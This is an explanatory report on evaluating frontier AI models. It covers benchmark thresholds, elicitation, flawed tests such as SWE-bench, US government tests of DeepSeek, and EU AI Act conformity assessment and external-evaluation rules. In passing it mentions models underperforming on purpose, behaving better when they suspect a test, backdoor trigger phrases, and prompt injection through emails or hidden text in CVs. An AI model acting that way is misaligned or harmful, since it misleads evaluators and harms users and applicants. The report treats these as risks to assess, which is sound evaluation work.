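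If anything, a high score is a reason to examine a model's dangers more closely, because the skills that make it good at software and science could also help it with hacking or biology. METR used a similar composite of benchmark scores to estimate how fast Anthropic's models were improving. But a safety assessor usually needs to know whether a model can reach a particular threshold, and a ranking can be misleading about that even if it includes the right test.

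Suppose a developer's safety framework requires extra protection once a model can solve half of a set of 40 security exercises. In each one, the model has to break into a simulated computer and retrieve a hidden code. The model solves 12 of the 40 at the first attempt, or 30%. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval shows how much that figure might vary with a different set of similar exercises:

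*0.30 ± 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 40) = 0.30 ± 0.14*

The interval runs from about 16% to 44%. All of it is below 50%, so the model seems safely under the threshold.

The assessor then gives the model ten attempts at each exercise and counts an exercise as solved if any attempt works. The model now solves 22 of the 40, or 55%. The interval is about 40% to 70%, which includes the threshold, so the assessor cannot be confident that the model has crossed it. But the model is no longer clearly below the threshold either, so a cautious developer would add the protection. With 400 exercises and the same 55%, the interval would narrow to about 50% to 60%.

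Both percentages are correct. The ranking reports 30% because a user normally gets one attempt and wants to know how often it will work. Testing the model on more exercises would make the 30% estimate more precise, but would not turn it into the 55% figure. The safety assessor needs the 55% because a criminal who fails can often try again. A threshold of "50%" is therefore incomplete unless the safety framework also specifies how many attempts the model gets.

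The assessor also can't calculate the second figure from the first. If every exercise were equally hard and each attempt had an independent 30% chance of success, the model would solve 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, of the exercises within ten attempts. It solved only 55%, which suggests that it finds some exercises fairly easy and others almost impossible. The assessor has to run the extra attempts to find out how many exercises are in each group.

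Ten attempts are not always realistic. A failed break-in may alert the people who guard the computer. The attacker also has to recognise success, which is easy when the goal is a hidden code but much harder when a model produces ten laboratory procedures and nine would fail. For that kind of danger, the first-attempt figure may be closer to what an attacker could achieve.

### Getting the most out of a model

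Elicitation is an assessor's effort to get the best performance a model can give, for example by allowing it more attempts or letting it work for longer. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 on the index at its lowest effort setting, one point less than the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 at its highest. At its own highest setting, Opus 5.5 scores 58, at ten times the cost. A safety assessor who tested Opus 5.5 only at the lowest setting would badly underestimate what it can do.

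The harness also affects scores. Artificial Analysis uses the same harness for every model within a test, which is fair but may suit some models better than others. In Terminal-Bench-Science, for example, the harness stops any command that takes more than 30 seconds unless the model has run it in the background. A model that doesn't run long commands this way loses marks, which is right if the aim is to compare models under equal conditions. A safety assessor would change the harness, give the model advice and fix whatever was holding it back, until further work brought no improvement.

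The developer's safeguards affect what a test measures even more. Claude Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5 but adds guardrails (Artificial Analysis, 2026). If these safeguards flag a request as dangerous, the system can pass it to an older Claude model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on roughly 8% of the index's tasks. Independent evaluators had to choose between a "pure" score, without the older model's help, and a "practical" one that included refusals and substitute answers.

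Artificial Analysis chose the practical version, and it ran Fable 5.2 the same way. This is the right choice for buyers, who also get the older model's answers. But the flagged requests are the ones a safety assessor would most like the stronger model to answer. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 without the safeguards that released models have, which no ranking company could have done by buying access. An assessor should still test the safeguards afterwards, but separately from the model's capabilities.

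Elicitation never proves that a model cannot do something, because the assessor may not have found the right approach. The budget also limits elicitation. If the 40 invented exercises cost as much per attempt as index tasks do with Fable 5.2, ten attempts at each would cost more than $10,000. An assessor might pay that once for each important test, but a hostile government could spend far more on a single target. A model may also do badly on purpose, and extra attempts will not reveal that if it does badly every time.

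### When the test itself is faulty

Rankings and safety assessments depend on the same kinds of questions and grading, so they share many faults. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, has been used for both. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented it as part of the company's work on its Preparedness Framework, in which the ability to complete software tasks without human help was a key part of the medium risk level for autonomy. Developers soon used it to advertise how well their models could program.

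Each problem comes from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of a fault and the code as it was before someone fixed it, then writes a fix that has to pass hidden tests. Some tests check that the fault is gone, and others check that nothing else has broken.

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, the first of which is faulty grading. Engineers examined 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one, the hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the description, so a model could repair the fault perfectly and still fail because it had given the function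 a different name. In another, the tests checked repairs to three separate faults, but the description mentioned only one.

About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%, which left room for only about three percentage points of honest improvement.

The second reason is contamination, meaning that a model has seen the test problems or their answers during training. The Python projects are public, and many developers train on them. OpenAI had one of its models question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the problems. All three reproduced details of some problems or their solutions. Gemini 3 Flash recited a problem's text and the exact fix from its identification number alone. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible,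 and while reasoning about one of them, it recalled a detail missing from the task description.

Faulty grading makes a model look weaker than it is, and contamination makes it look stronger. If either fault affects every model equally, the ranking stays the same, but comparisons with a threshold become unreliable because they depend on the score itself. In those comparisons, underestimating a model is the more dangerous mistake. In the invented example, if the tests had wrongly rejected correct solutions to three exercises, the true result would be 25 of 40, or about 63%.

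OpenAI competes with the other companies on these benchmarks, so it is not a neutral judge of them. But the research group Epoch AI also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, and anyone can check the examples OpenAI published.

OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then examined this benchmark too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. Some have tests that are too strict, and others accept incomplete repairs. If so, only about 70% of the tasks are sound, and a model that scores 80.3% must have earned at least ten percentage points on broken ones. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on 8 July 2026, according to Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026). OpenAI also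 warned that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, the arguments developers make that a model is safe enough.

Artificial Analysis has tried to avoid these problems. Private questions or answers now account for 60% of the index, and FrontierCode gives no credit if a model has looked up the solution. The company also keeps correcting its grading. It once marked some correct programs as failures because they ran slowly. When it upgraded its AI judges in August, scores rose slightly although the models had not changed (Artificial Analysis, 2026). But keeping questions private makes it harder for outsiders to find faults in a test. They could find the faults in SWE-bench Verified only by reading its questions.

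Benchmarks also become saturated, meaning that the best models solve nearly every problem and the test can no longer rank them. Artificial Analysis removed three saturated or ageing tests in January 2026 and has replaced several more since. For the physics test, it dropped the 30 problems that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. A saturated test is still informative in a safety assessment, but the result is worrying. The model can do everything in the test, so the test can no longer show that the danger is absent.

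Even a private, well-graded and difficult test may measure the wrong thing. FrontierCode is meant to show whether a maintainer would accept a change, which is closer to real programming than passing hidden tests. But an AI judge, not a maintainer, grades the model's work using criteria that maintainers helped write, and how well its decisions match theirs must be tested separately. Safety assessors face the same problem when they use virology questions to estimate how much a model would help in a laboratory.

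### The US government tests DeepSeek

Government assessments sometimes combine a ranking with a safety test. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* says that CAISI compared three of them with four American models, as part of a federal plan that calls for evaluations of foreign AI. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* says in a single sentence that DeepSeek lags behind in performance, cost, security and adoption. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* gives a more detailed summary, which allows the findings to be separated.

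| Finding | Kind of finding | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek did worse on nearly all of 19 benchmarks, especially in software engineering and cybersecurity | Performance | Buyers choosing a model |
| It cost more to use | Performance for the price | Buyers choosing a model |
| It was far more vulnerable to hijacking | Security | Companies that let it act on their behalf |
| It was far more vulnerable to jailbreaking | Security | People whom its users might harm |
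| It repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often | Reliability and political content | Readers of its answers |
| Downloads had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025 | Adoption | Anyone estimating how many people the other findings affect |

Hijacking is an attack on the user of an AI agent. Someone hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email, and the agent follows them. In jailbreaking, the user tries to misuse the model. A company that plans to connect a model to its email should care a great deal about hijacking and perhaps not much about jailbreaking.

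DeepSeek's weak cybersecurity result counts against it in a ranking but in its favour in a safety assessment, because a model that is worse at hacking is less useful to a criminal. Listing the result among DeepSeek's risks would therefore be a mistake, although it is a drawback for a company that wants help defending its network.

CAISI's security findings are also comparisons. It found DeepSeek "far more vulnerable" than American models, but without a threshold, readers can't tell whether DeepSeek's vulnerability was too high for a particular use or whether the American models' was low enough. Digital Watch notes that CAISI works under a plan that aims to secure American leadership in AI. This isn't evidence that the measurements were wrong, but it is a reason to look closely at which tests and rivals CAISI chose.

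DeepSeek could not have refused the assessment, because it publishes its models' weights and anyone can download and test them. Open weights also make the jailbreaking result less important for severe risks, since a skilled attacker can train the refusals away. An assessor of an open model therefore mainly needs to know what the model can do without refusals.

CAISI has since assessed several other Chinese models, including Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*). In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks and placed it about eight months behind the best American models (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). This is a performance finding, even though one of the five subjects tested was cybersecurity.

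NIST's published results also show how much the choice of test matters. On SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI had abandoned two months earlier, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and kept private, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%, so the gap grew from seven points to 34. Contamination may be part of the explanation, but the smaller American model GPT-5.4 mini went from 73% to 41%, a slightly larger drop than DeepSeek's. Scores on the older benchmark were probably too close to the ceiling to distinguish strong models from very strong ones.

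CAISI has also agreed, according to NIST, to support AI evaluation for federal purchasing, where a ranking is useful. Its work on Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, was closer to a safety assessment. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint evaluation with the British institute that covered only the model's cybersecurity capabilities. Moonshot had released the model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. Until then the company could still restrict who used the model, but it could not recall the weights once people had downloaded them.

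## Conformity assessment of a high-risk system under the EU AI Act

EU law has long required makers of toys, lifts and many other goods to show that a product meets legal requirements before it goes on the market. This procedure is called conformity assessment, and the 2024 AI Act extends it to AI systems that it classes as high-risk. A software company may use a ranking to choose a model for a hiring tool, but a high score does not make the finished tool legal to sell in the EU.

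A hypothetical vendor sells software that reads CVs, scores each applicant from 0 to 100 for a particular job and forwards the best applications to a recruiter. The software sends each CV, with instructions, to a frontier model that another company runs, and the vendor has not trained a model itself. Under the Act, the vendor is the system's provider and has most of the duties. An employer that uses the system is a deployer and has fewer duties.

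### Why CV screening is high-risk

A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product, such as a medical device, that already needs a safety check under other EU laws, or because it serves one of the sensitive purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, which include education, credit, policing and employment. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives CV-sorting software as an example, so the vendor's product is on the list.

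Listed systems are exempt if they pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform only a narrow procedural task. Software that converts CVs into a common format might qualify. A tool that scores applicants does not, because the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, and predicting how well someone would do a job is profiling. The European classification depends mainly on the purpose the vendor states in its instructions and advertising, whereas in New York an employer can take a tool out of the law's scope by giving its score less weight.

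A vendor that claims the exemption decides for itself whether it qualifies, but it must document its reasons, show them to the authorities on request and register the system in an EU database. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, kept the registration requirement but shortened the form. The Commission has released draft guidelines on classification, according to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026).

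An employer that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants gives it a high-risk purpose. The employer then becomes the provider, perhaps without meaning to, and takes on the duties that the vendor would have had. The chatbot's maker must supply documentation, explain known failures and give access for testing, unless it has clearly specified, for example in its terms of use, that nobody may turn the chatbot into a high-risk system. In that case, the employer would still have a provider's legal duties but might have no practical way to fulfil them.

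### What the vendor has to show

The Act sets seven requirements for the system itself.

| Requirement | What the Act asks for | What the vendor might do |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Find and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life | Test whether the tool marks people down for career breaks |
| Data | Relevant, sufficiently representative data, examined for bias | Include older applicants and foreign degrees in the test data |
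| Technical documentation | A file that demonstrates compliance | Describe the model, the instructions it receives and every test |
| Logs | Automatic records of the system's operation | Record which version of the model scored each CV |
| Instructions | Information on what the system can and cannot do | Warn employers about languages the vendor has not tested |
| Human oversight | People who can understand, override and stop the system | Show reasons beside each score and let recruiters open rejected applications |
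| Accuracy, robustness and security | An appropriate level of each for the purpose | Measure errors, and try CVs with hidden text that tells the model to give full marks |

The Act requires the vendor to test the system against measures and thresholds that the vendor has set beforehand. It doesn't specify their values, and uses words such as "appropriate" and "sufficiently" instead.

Suppose the vendor decides that the tool must forward at least 90% of the applicants whom experienced recruiters considered qualified. In a test on old applications, the tool forwards 552 of 600 such applicants, or 92%, and passes. But 50 of the 600 were over 55, and the tool forwarded only 40 of those, or 80%. The 95% confidence interval for the older group, using the normal approximation, runs from about 69% to 91%. The tool may be treating older applicants worse, or the sample may have been unlucky. A careful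 vendor would collect more applications from older people before selling the tool. But a vendor could instead write that the remaining risk is acceptable, and nobody outside the company would see that statement before the tool went on sale. The result also depends on the recruiters' judgments, so if they were prejudiced, the 92% partly measures how well the tool has copied their prejudice.

To look for ethnic bias, the vendor needs to know applicants' ethnic origin, which EU data protection law treats as especially sensitive. The amended Act lets the vendor use such data if this is strictly necessary and if artificial or anonymised data would not work. The vendor must restrict access to the data and delete it once the bias is corrected. This puts the vendor in a better position than auditors in New York, who often did not know the race or sex of many applicants, but applicants may still not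 supply the data.

The vendor also needs a quality management system, with written procedures for design, testing, data, risk, incidents and responsibility. It resembles the management system certified under ISO/IEC 42001, but its purpose is to make sure a particular product complies with the law. Small companies may run a simpler version, as long as it provides the same level of protection.

### Who checks

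The vendor of a CV-screening tool carries out the conformity assessment without an outside assessor. This procedure, called internal control, has three steps, set out in Annex VI of the Act. The vendor first verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements. It then examines the technical documentation to decide whether the tool meets the Act's requirements too. Finally, it confirms that its design process and its plan for monitoring the tool after sale match the documentation.

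Under Annex VII, a notified body, which is an organisation that a government has designated to check products, assesses the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. It has full access to the data that the provider used for training and testing. If the provider's tests are not convincing, the notified body runs its own. It may ask for access to the trained model when every other reasonable means has failed. The provider must pass this assessment to get a certificate and sell the system, and must accept periodic audits afterwards.

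| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| CV screening, exam scoring, credit scoring and nearly everything else in Annex III | The provider |
| Biometric systems whose provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Other biometric systems | A notified body |
| AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device | Whoever the law on that product requires, often a notified body |

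Biometric systems identify or categorise people, or infer their emotions, from physical features such as faces. If a vendor added emotion recognition to video interviews, a notified body would probably never assess the system, because the Act prohibits emotion recognition in workplaces.

For seven of the eight areas in Annex III, no third party takes part in the assessment before the product is sold. The Frontier Model Forum separated regulatory compliance assessment from third-party safety assessment, but much compliance assessment involves no third party. Unlike New York, which requires an independent auditor but no particular result, the EU sets requirements for the product and lets the vendor decide whether it meets them.

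According to the Act's preamble, outside assessment should start with a narrow scope because professional certifiers had experience of product safety, but AI systems of this kind posed different risks. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to other areas in Annex III. A shortage of competent assessors is a good reason to wait, but it does not make self-assessment reliable, because the vendor profits from a favourable conclusion, much as a frontier developer does when it decides that its own model is below a threshold.

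The main deterrent is the risk that an authority will check for violations later. A provider that breaks these rules faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies. New York's experience suggests that such penalties achieve little unless someone looks for violations.

### The declaration, the CE mark and monitoring

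Once satisfied that the product complies with the Act, the vendor signs an EU declaration of conformity. The declaration identifies the product, states that it complies and makes the vendor responsible for that statement. The vendor keeps the declaration and the technical file for ten years. It also puts the CE mark on the product, in digital form if the product is only software, and registers itself and the product in the EU database.

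Systems with the CE mark can have received very different amounts of scrutiny. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number follows the mark. The CV tool's mark has no number, so an employer who knows this rule can tell that only the vendor assessed the tool, though most applicants will never see the mark.

After the sale, the vendor collects evidence of how the tool performs with real applicants. It must report serious incidents, including breaches of the laws that protect fundamental rights, usually within 15 days of learning of them. The employer must assign competent people to oversee the tool, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it uses the tool. The vendor must assess the tool again if it makes a substantial modification, meaning a change that it had not planned for in the original assessment and that could affect compliance. Replacing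 the underlying model would often qualify.

National authorities supervise this vendor. If the model's developer had built and sold the CV tool itself, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, would be the supervisor. The 2026 amendments let the AI Office enter business premises in the EU, order a company to give it access to an AI system, and appoint independent auditors to help. Outsiders can therefore examine a self-assessed product, but only after people have started using it.

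### Harmonised standards

The vendor will eventually be able to use harmonised standards to work out what "appropriate" accuracy means. European standards organisations write these technical standards at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal has published a reference to a standard, a vendor that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume that the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. A vendor may prove compliance in another way, but it then has to defend its own methods.

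European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a summary that its author updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission asked two organisations, CEN and CENELEC, for standards in May 2023. They missed the first deadline, in April 2025, and a second in August 2025.

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the publication of a standard for quality management systems. The presumption of conformity began on 14 October 2026, when the Official Journal published the standard's reference, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The other standards for high-risk systems were still in development that month.

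The new standard, EN 18286, changes less for the CV vendor than CEN-CENELEC's announcement suggests. In its request for the standards, the European Commission explained that the presumption of conformity extends only to the requirements a standard covers. EN 18286 covers the vendor's procedures, so a vendor that follows it can presume that it has a proper process for testing accuracy, but not that its tool is accurate. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate creates no presumption, because that standard is not harmonised under the Act.

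The lack of harmonised standards matters even more for biometric systems, because their providers may assess themselves only if they have fully applied such standards or common specifications. If the missing standards are not ready before the rules apply, and the Commission has not adopted common specifications instead, all of these providers will need a notified body to carry out the assessment.

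CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, yet their standards will determine much of what the law requires in practice. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced on 27 November that the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, had asked the Commission to be more open about how the standards are developed. Her inquiry, which followed a complaint in July 2025, found no maladministration (European Ombudsman, 2026). Openness is important because a committee that decides how large a gap between older and younger applicants is tolerable is making a political choice as well as a technical one.

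### The delay to December 2027

The vendor does not have to do any of this yet. The rules for high-risk systems in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation, which entered into force six days earlier, postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the rules for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The European Parliament and Council said the postponement was needed because standards were missing and some member states had not set up their authorities in time. They argued that keeping the old date would have significantly raised costs and put the effective application of the rules at risk. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) describes the aim as preventing legal uncertainty and records the final vote as 423 in favour and 57 against, with 174 abstentions.

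This argument is strongest where a company needs a standard to know what the law requires, such as what counts as an appropriate level of accuracy. It is also strong for biometric systems, whose providers could have faced compulsory outside assessment before there were enough notified bodies to do it. It is weaker for duties such as keeping logs, writing instructions and letting a recruiter overrule a score, which a competent vendor can do without a standard.

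Critics disagree about what is wrong with the delay. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real". In her view, the EU postponed the requirements but left the overregulation in place. If she is right, companies will face the same burden in December 2027.

People who want stronger protection object that job applicants must wait another 16 months for safeguards the EU agreed on in 2024. Discrimination laws apply in the meantime, but an applicant who suspects that a tool is biased will find it harder to prove without the logs and documentation the AI Act requires. The new dates are at least fixed, so the duties will begin even if the standards are late again, unless legislators postpone them a second time.

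The delay also enlarges an exemption for older systems. A system already on the market on 2 December 2027 does not have to comply until its design changes significantly. The exemption depends on when the first copy went on sale, so if the vendor launches its tool in November 2027, it can go on selling the same design to new customers for years without a conformity assessment. A supermarket chain could rely on the exemption indefinitely, but systems intended for public authorities, such as a city government, have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

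The exemption may not last long for a tool built on a frontier model, because developers retire old models and switching to a new one would probably count as a significant change. Until the switch, the vendor has a reason to avoid redesigning the tool, even if a redesign would make it fairer.

### What the assessment leaves out

The vendor has to consider its product's intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as an applicant hiding instructions in a CV or a recruiter accepting every score without reading the applications. But the vendor does not have to find out whether the underlying model could write malicious software or help someone make a weapon, because nobody can use the tool for either if it only accepts CVs and only returns scores.

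The finding of a conformity assessment applies to the product, not the model. Two vendors could build CV-screening tools on the same model, and one tool might comply while the other failed because its vendor gave the model careless instructions. A CE mark on the first tool also doesn't cover a hospital's use of the same model to sort patients, which would be a new system with a new purpose and would need its own assessment. A separate chapter of the Act sets out duties on the underlying model.

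### Whether the model needs an audit first

The vendor knows its own instructions, tests and customers, but it knows the model mainly from the outside. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company that builds on somebody else's model is fully credible only if the underlying model or system has been audited too. They would concentrate on the model's developer because an improvement there benefits every product built on the model, but they accept that high-risk uses also need their own assessments.

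Some of the statements in the CV vendor's file can be checked without an audit of the model, and auditing the developer would add little to them. Anyone with the records can confirm that the tool forwarded 552 of 600 qualified applicants. The vendor can also take a thousand CVs, change only the names and compare the scores. If the CVs score lower with foreign names, the tool has a problem, whatever the cause.

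Other statements by the vendor go beyond what it has tested. It may tell employers that next year's applicants will get the same treatment as those in the test, but this holds only if the developer does not alter the model in the meantime. If somebody tampered with the model's training so that a certain phrase in a CV always produces a high score, the vendor's tests would miss this unless they happened to contain the phrase. The vendor also cannot directly find out what data the developer trained the model on, although that data may explain a bias that the vendor's own tests have found. In these cases, Brundage and colleagues are right that the vendor's conclusions depend on facts further up the supply chain.

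A serious worry in alignment evaluations is that a model may behave better when it suspects a test. This is a smaller problem for this vendor, which can test the tool on real past applications in exactly the form the tool will later receive, so the model has little to help it tell a test from real use.

The AI Act addresses this dependence by requiring the vendor and the model's developer to make a written agreement on the information, technical access and other help the vendor needs to comply. Since the 2026 amendments, failing to make one can lead to a fine. The agreement could secure a fixed version of the model, notice of changes and a description of known weaknesses. But the vendor would still rely on the developer's word, and a small company has little power to negotiate with a frontier developer. An independent audit would give the vendor more reliable evidence, and hundreds of vendors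 could share the same audit.

Contracts work less well for models that anyone can download. The Act exempts suppliers of free and open-source components from the written agreement, but the exemption does not cover general-purpose models. The developer of a downloadable model may not know that the vendor exists. But the vendor can examine the model's internals and keep its own copy, which nobody can change without the vendor's knowledge. Brundage and colleagues limit their proposal to models whose weights are not public.

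The proposal also covers only models within about a year of the best available. A CV vendor has good reasons to use an older model, which may be cheaper and would let the vendor avoid a new conformity assessment. By 2028, the model in its product could be far too old for a frontier audit, and any audit from the model's first year might no longer be valid.

Brundage and colleagues also assume that there is a downstream audit to make credible, but the CV vendor assesses itself. If the EU required an audit of the model and changed nothing else, an independent expert would examine the developer, but nobody independent would check whether the tool rejects qualified people over 55. An outside test of the finished product would be more useful to these applicants.

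## Outside evaluation of the most capable models under the EU Code of Practice

The AI Act also places duties on the company that trains the model inside a CV-screening tool. Unlike the rules for high-risk systems, these duties already apply. For the most capable models, the duties include looking for severe risks, and a code of practice calls for developers to let outsiders look for them too. Much of what a developer does to comply is therefore safety evaluation as the Frontier Model Forum describes it, although the Forum treats compliance assessment as a separate category.

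### Which models pose systemic risk

The Act's strictest rules for models cover those with "systemic risk". It defines this as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely through the products built on them. The rules apply to a model if it has such capabilities or the European Commission designates it.

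Capabilities are hard to measure in advance, so the Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six calculations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵ calculations, which is above the threshold. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on the same text would need only about 0.6 × 10²⁵, but the total also includes later fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. If those took another 0.5 × 10²⁵ calculations, the smaller model would exceed the threshold too.

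The European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's preamble, calls computing power one of the relevant approximations for what a model can do and describes the threshold as an initial one. The threshold's main advantage is that it can be applied early, because developers plan their computing power long before training ends. They must notify the AI Office within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that they will, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*. The disadvantage is that an efficient developer can stay below the threshold with a dangerous model, though the Commission can still designate that model. An inefficient developer can also reach the threshold with a mediocre model, but can then contest the presumption with evidence of what the model can do, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*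 (2025) explains.

### Article 55 and the Code

Article 55 requires providers of these models, usually their developers, to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing; to assess and reduce systemic risks; to report serious incidents without undue delay; and to protect the model and its hardware against cyberattack. It doesn't require them to use an outside evaluator.

That requirement comes from the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must show another way that it meets Article 55. Signing is not conclusive evidence of compliance. European Parliament Research notes that only harmonised standards create a presumption of conformity, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models.

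The first draft of the Code mentioned the AI Office as a possible tester before release, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. In the final version, the provider chooses the evaluators. Anthropic's decision not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the UK AI Security Institute would therefore not have breached the Code, as long as another qualified evaluator had tested the model or an exception applied.

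### When an outsider must test the model

Signatories must assess four risks for every model: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. They must also look for other risks. The provider's own staff must test the model for each systemic risk before release, and independent external evaluators must do so too unless one of two exceptions applies.

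Under the first exception, the provider doesn't need an outside evaluator if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. The provider also must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm, or know of any difference in its design, tendencies or safeguards that would materially increase the risk.

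The comparison is separate for each risk. Suppose a provider makes a cheaper version of an older model. The older model scores 62% on a biology benchmark and 40% on a cybersecurity benchmark, and the new one scores 58% and 47%. If the new model meets the other conditions, it needs no outside evaluation for biological weapons, but it probably needs one for cyberattacks.

A reference model must normally have been through the Code's full risk assessment, but a model released before the Code's publication in July 2025 can also serve if there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. Those models are now too far behind for this exception to matter much for a new frontier model. The allowance for minor increases could matter more, because the Code doesn't clearly rule out using a model exempted in this way as the reference for the next one. A series of minor increases could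 then add up to a large one without the provider ever bringing in an outside evaluator.

The second exception applies when a provider fails to appoint qualified evaluators despite searching early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notifying any it identified. The provider can then proceed without outside evaluators but must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

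### Qualifications, access and time

An evaluator must know the risk being assessed, have experience testing models, keep its systems secure and agree to protect confidential information. The Code suggests a relevant doctorate, three years of relevant work or the development of a widely used test as evidence of expertise. This requirement is much more specialised than the one year of AI experience that ISO/IEC 42006 requires of certification auditors.

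To count as independent, an evaluator must not depend on the provider financially or operationally and must be free to reach its own conclusions. The Code doesn't specify how large a fee, or how much free use of a model, would make an evaluator dependent. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) shows that in June 2026 the AI Office was still asking experts how independent evaluators should have to be and what qualifications they should need.

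The provider owes evaluators four things:

- Access to the model. Where appropriate, this includes its internal computations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards.
- Information, such as the model's standing instructions, relevant training data and earlier test results.
- Time. The Code gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests.
- Computing power, engineering help and enough staff to run long tests and repeat them.

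The provider may not store or analyse the evaluators' questions and the model's answers without permission, because it could otherwise train the next model on the test.

A provider that had to find a new evaluator might need a four-week public call followed by four weeks of testing. Eight weeks is a long time in an industry where Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 and introduced its successor in November, so providers have good reason to keep evaluators under contract.

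After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they normally cannot delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days. METR had to negotiate its right to publish with Anthropic, but the Code sets minimum publication rights for evaluators who test a signatory's released model.

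### What the AI Office receives

The provider describes all this in a Model Report, which the AI Office normally receives by the day of release. A provider acting in good faith may send the full report up to 15 business days later if it supplies a shorter one first. Only national security laws can justify redactions.

The report must explain why the provider considers the remaining risk acceptable and what would invalidate that reasoning. It must give the relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test, so that the AI Office can interpret the scores itself. The provider must also explain why it chose its outside evaluators, what access they had, and how their findings affected the decision to release the model. It must attach their reports if they are available and confidentiality allows. If it used no outside evaluator, it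 must justify the exception.

The AI Office therefore sees more than readers of METR's heavily redacted November assessment of Anthropic could. The public may get only a summary, and the provider can remove sensitive commercial information from it.

### Who signed

Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, IBM and Cohere signed the Code, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, according to extracts from the Commission's page that AI for Less Suffering reproduces. Anthropic and Amazon also signed the Code. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and DeepSeek and Alibaba were not among the first signatories. These three companies must still meet Article 55 if they put a model with systemic risk on the EU market, but they have not promised to use an outside evaluator.

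The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares the practices of eight developers against the Code's rule. Four of them, Meta and three Chinese companies, never accepted the rule.

### Three separate acts

A headline that a model has "passed EU safety checks" could refer to any of three acts.

| Act | Who does it | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | The outside evaluator | What can the model do, and how does it tend to behave? | Test results |
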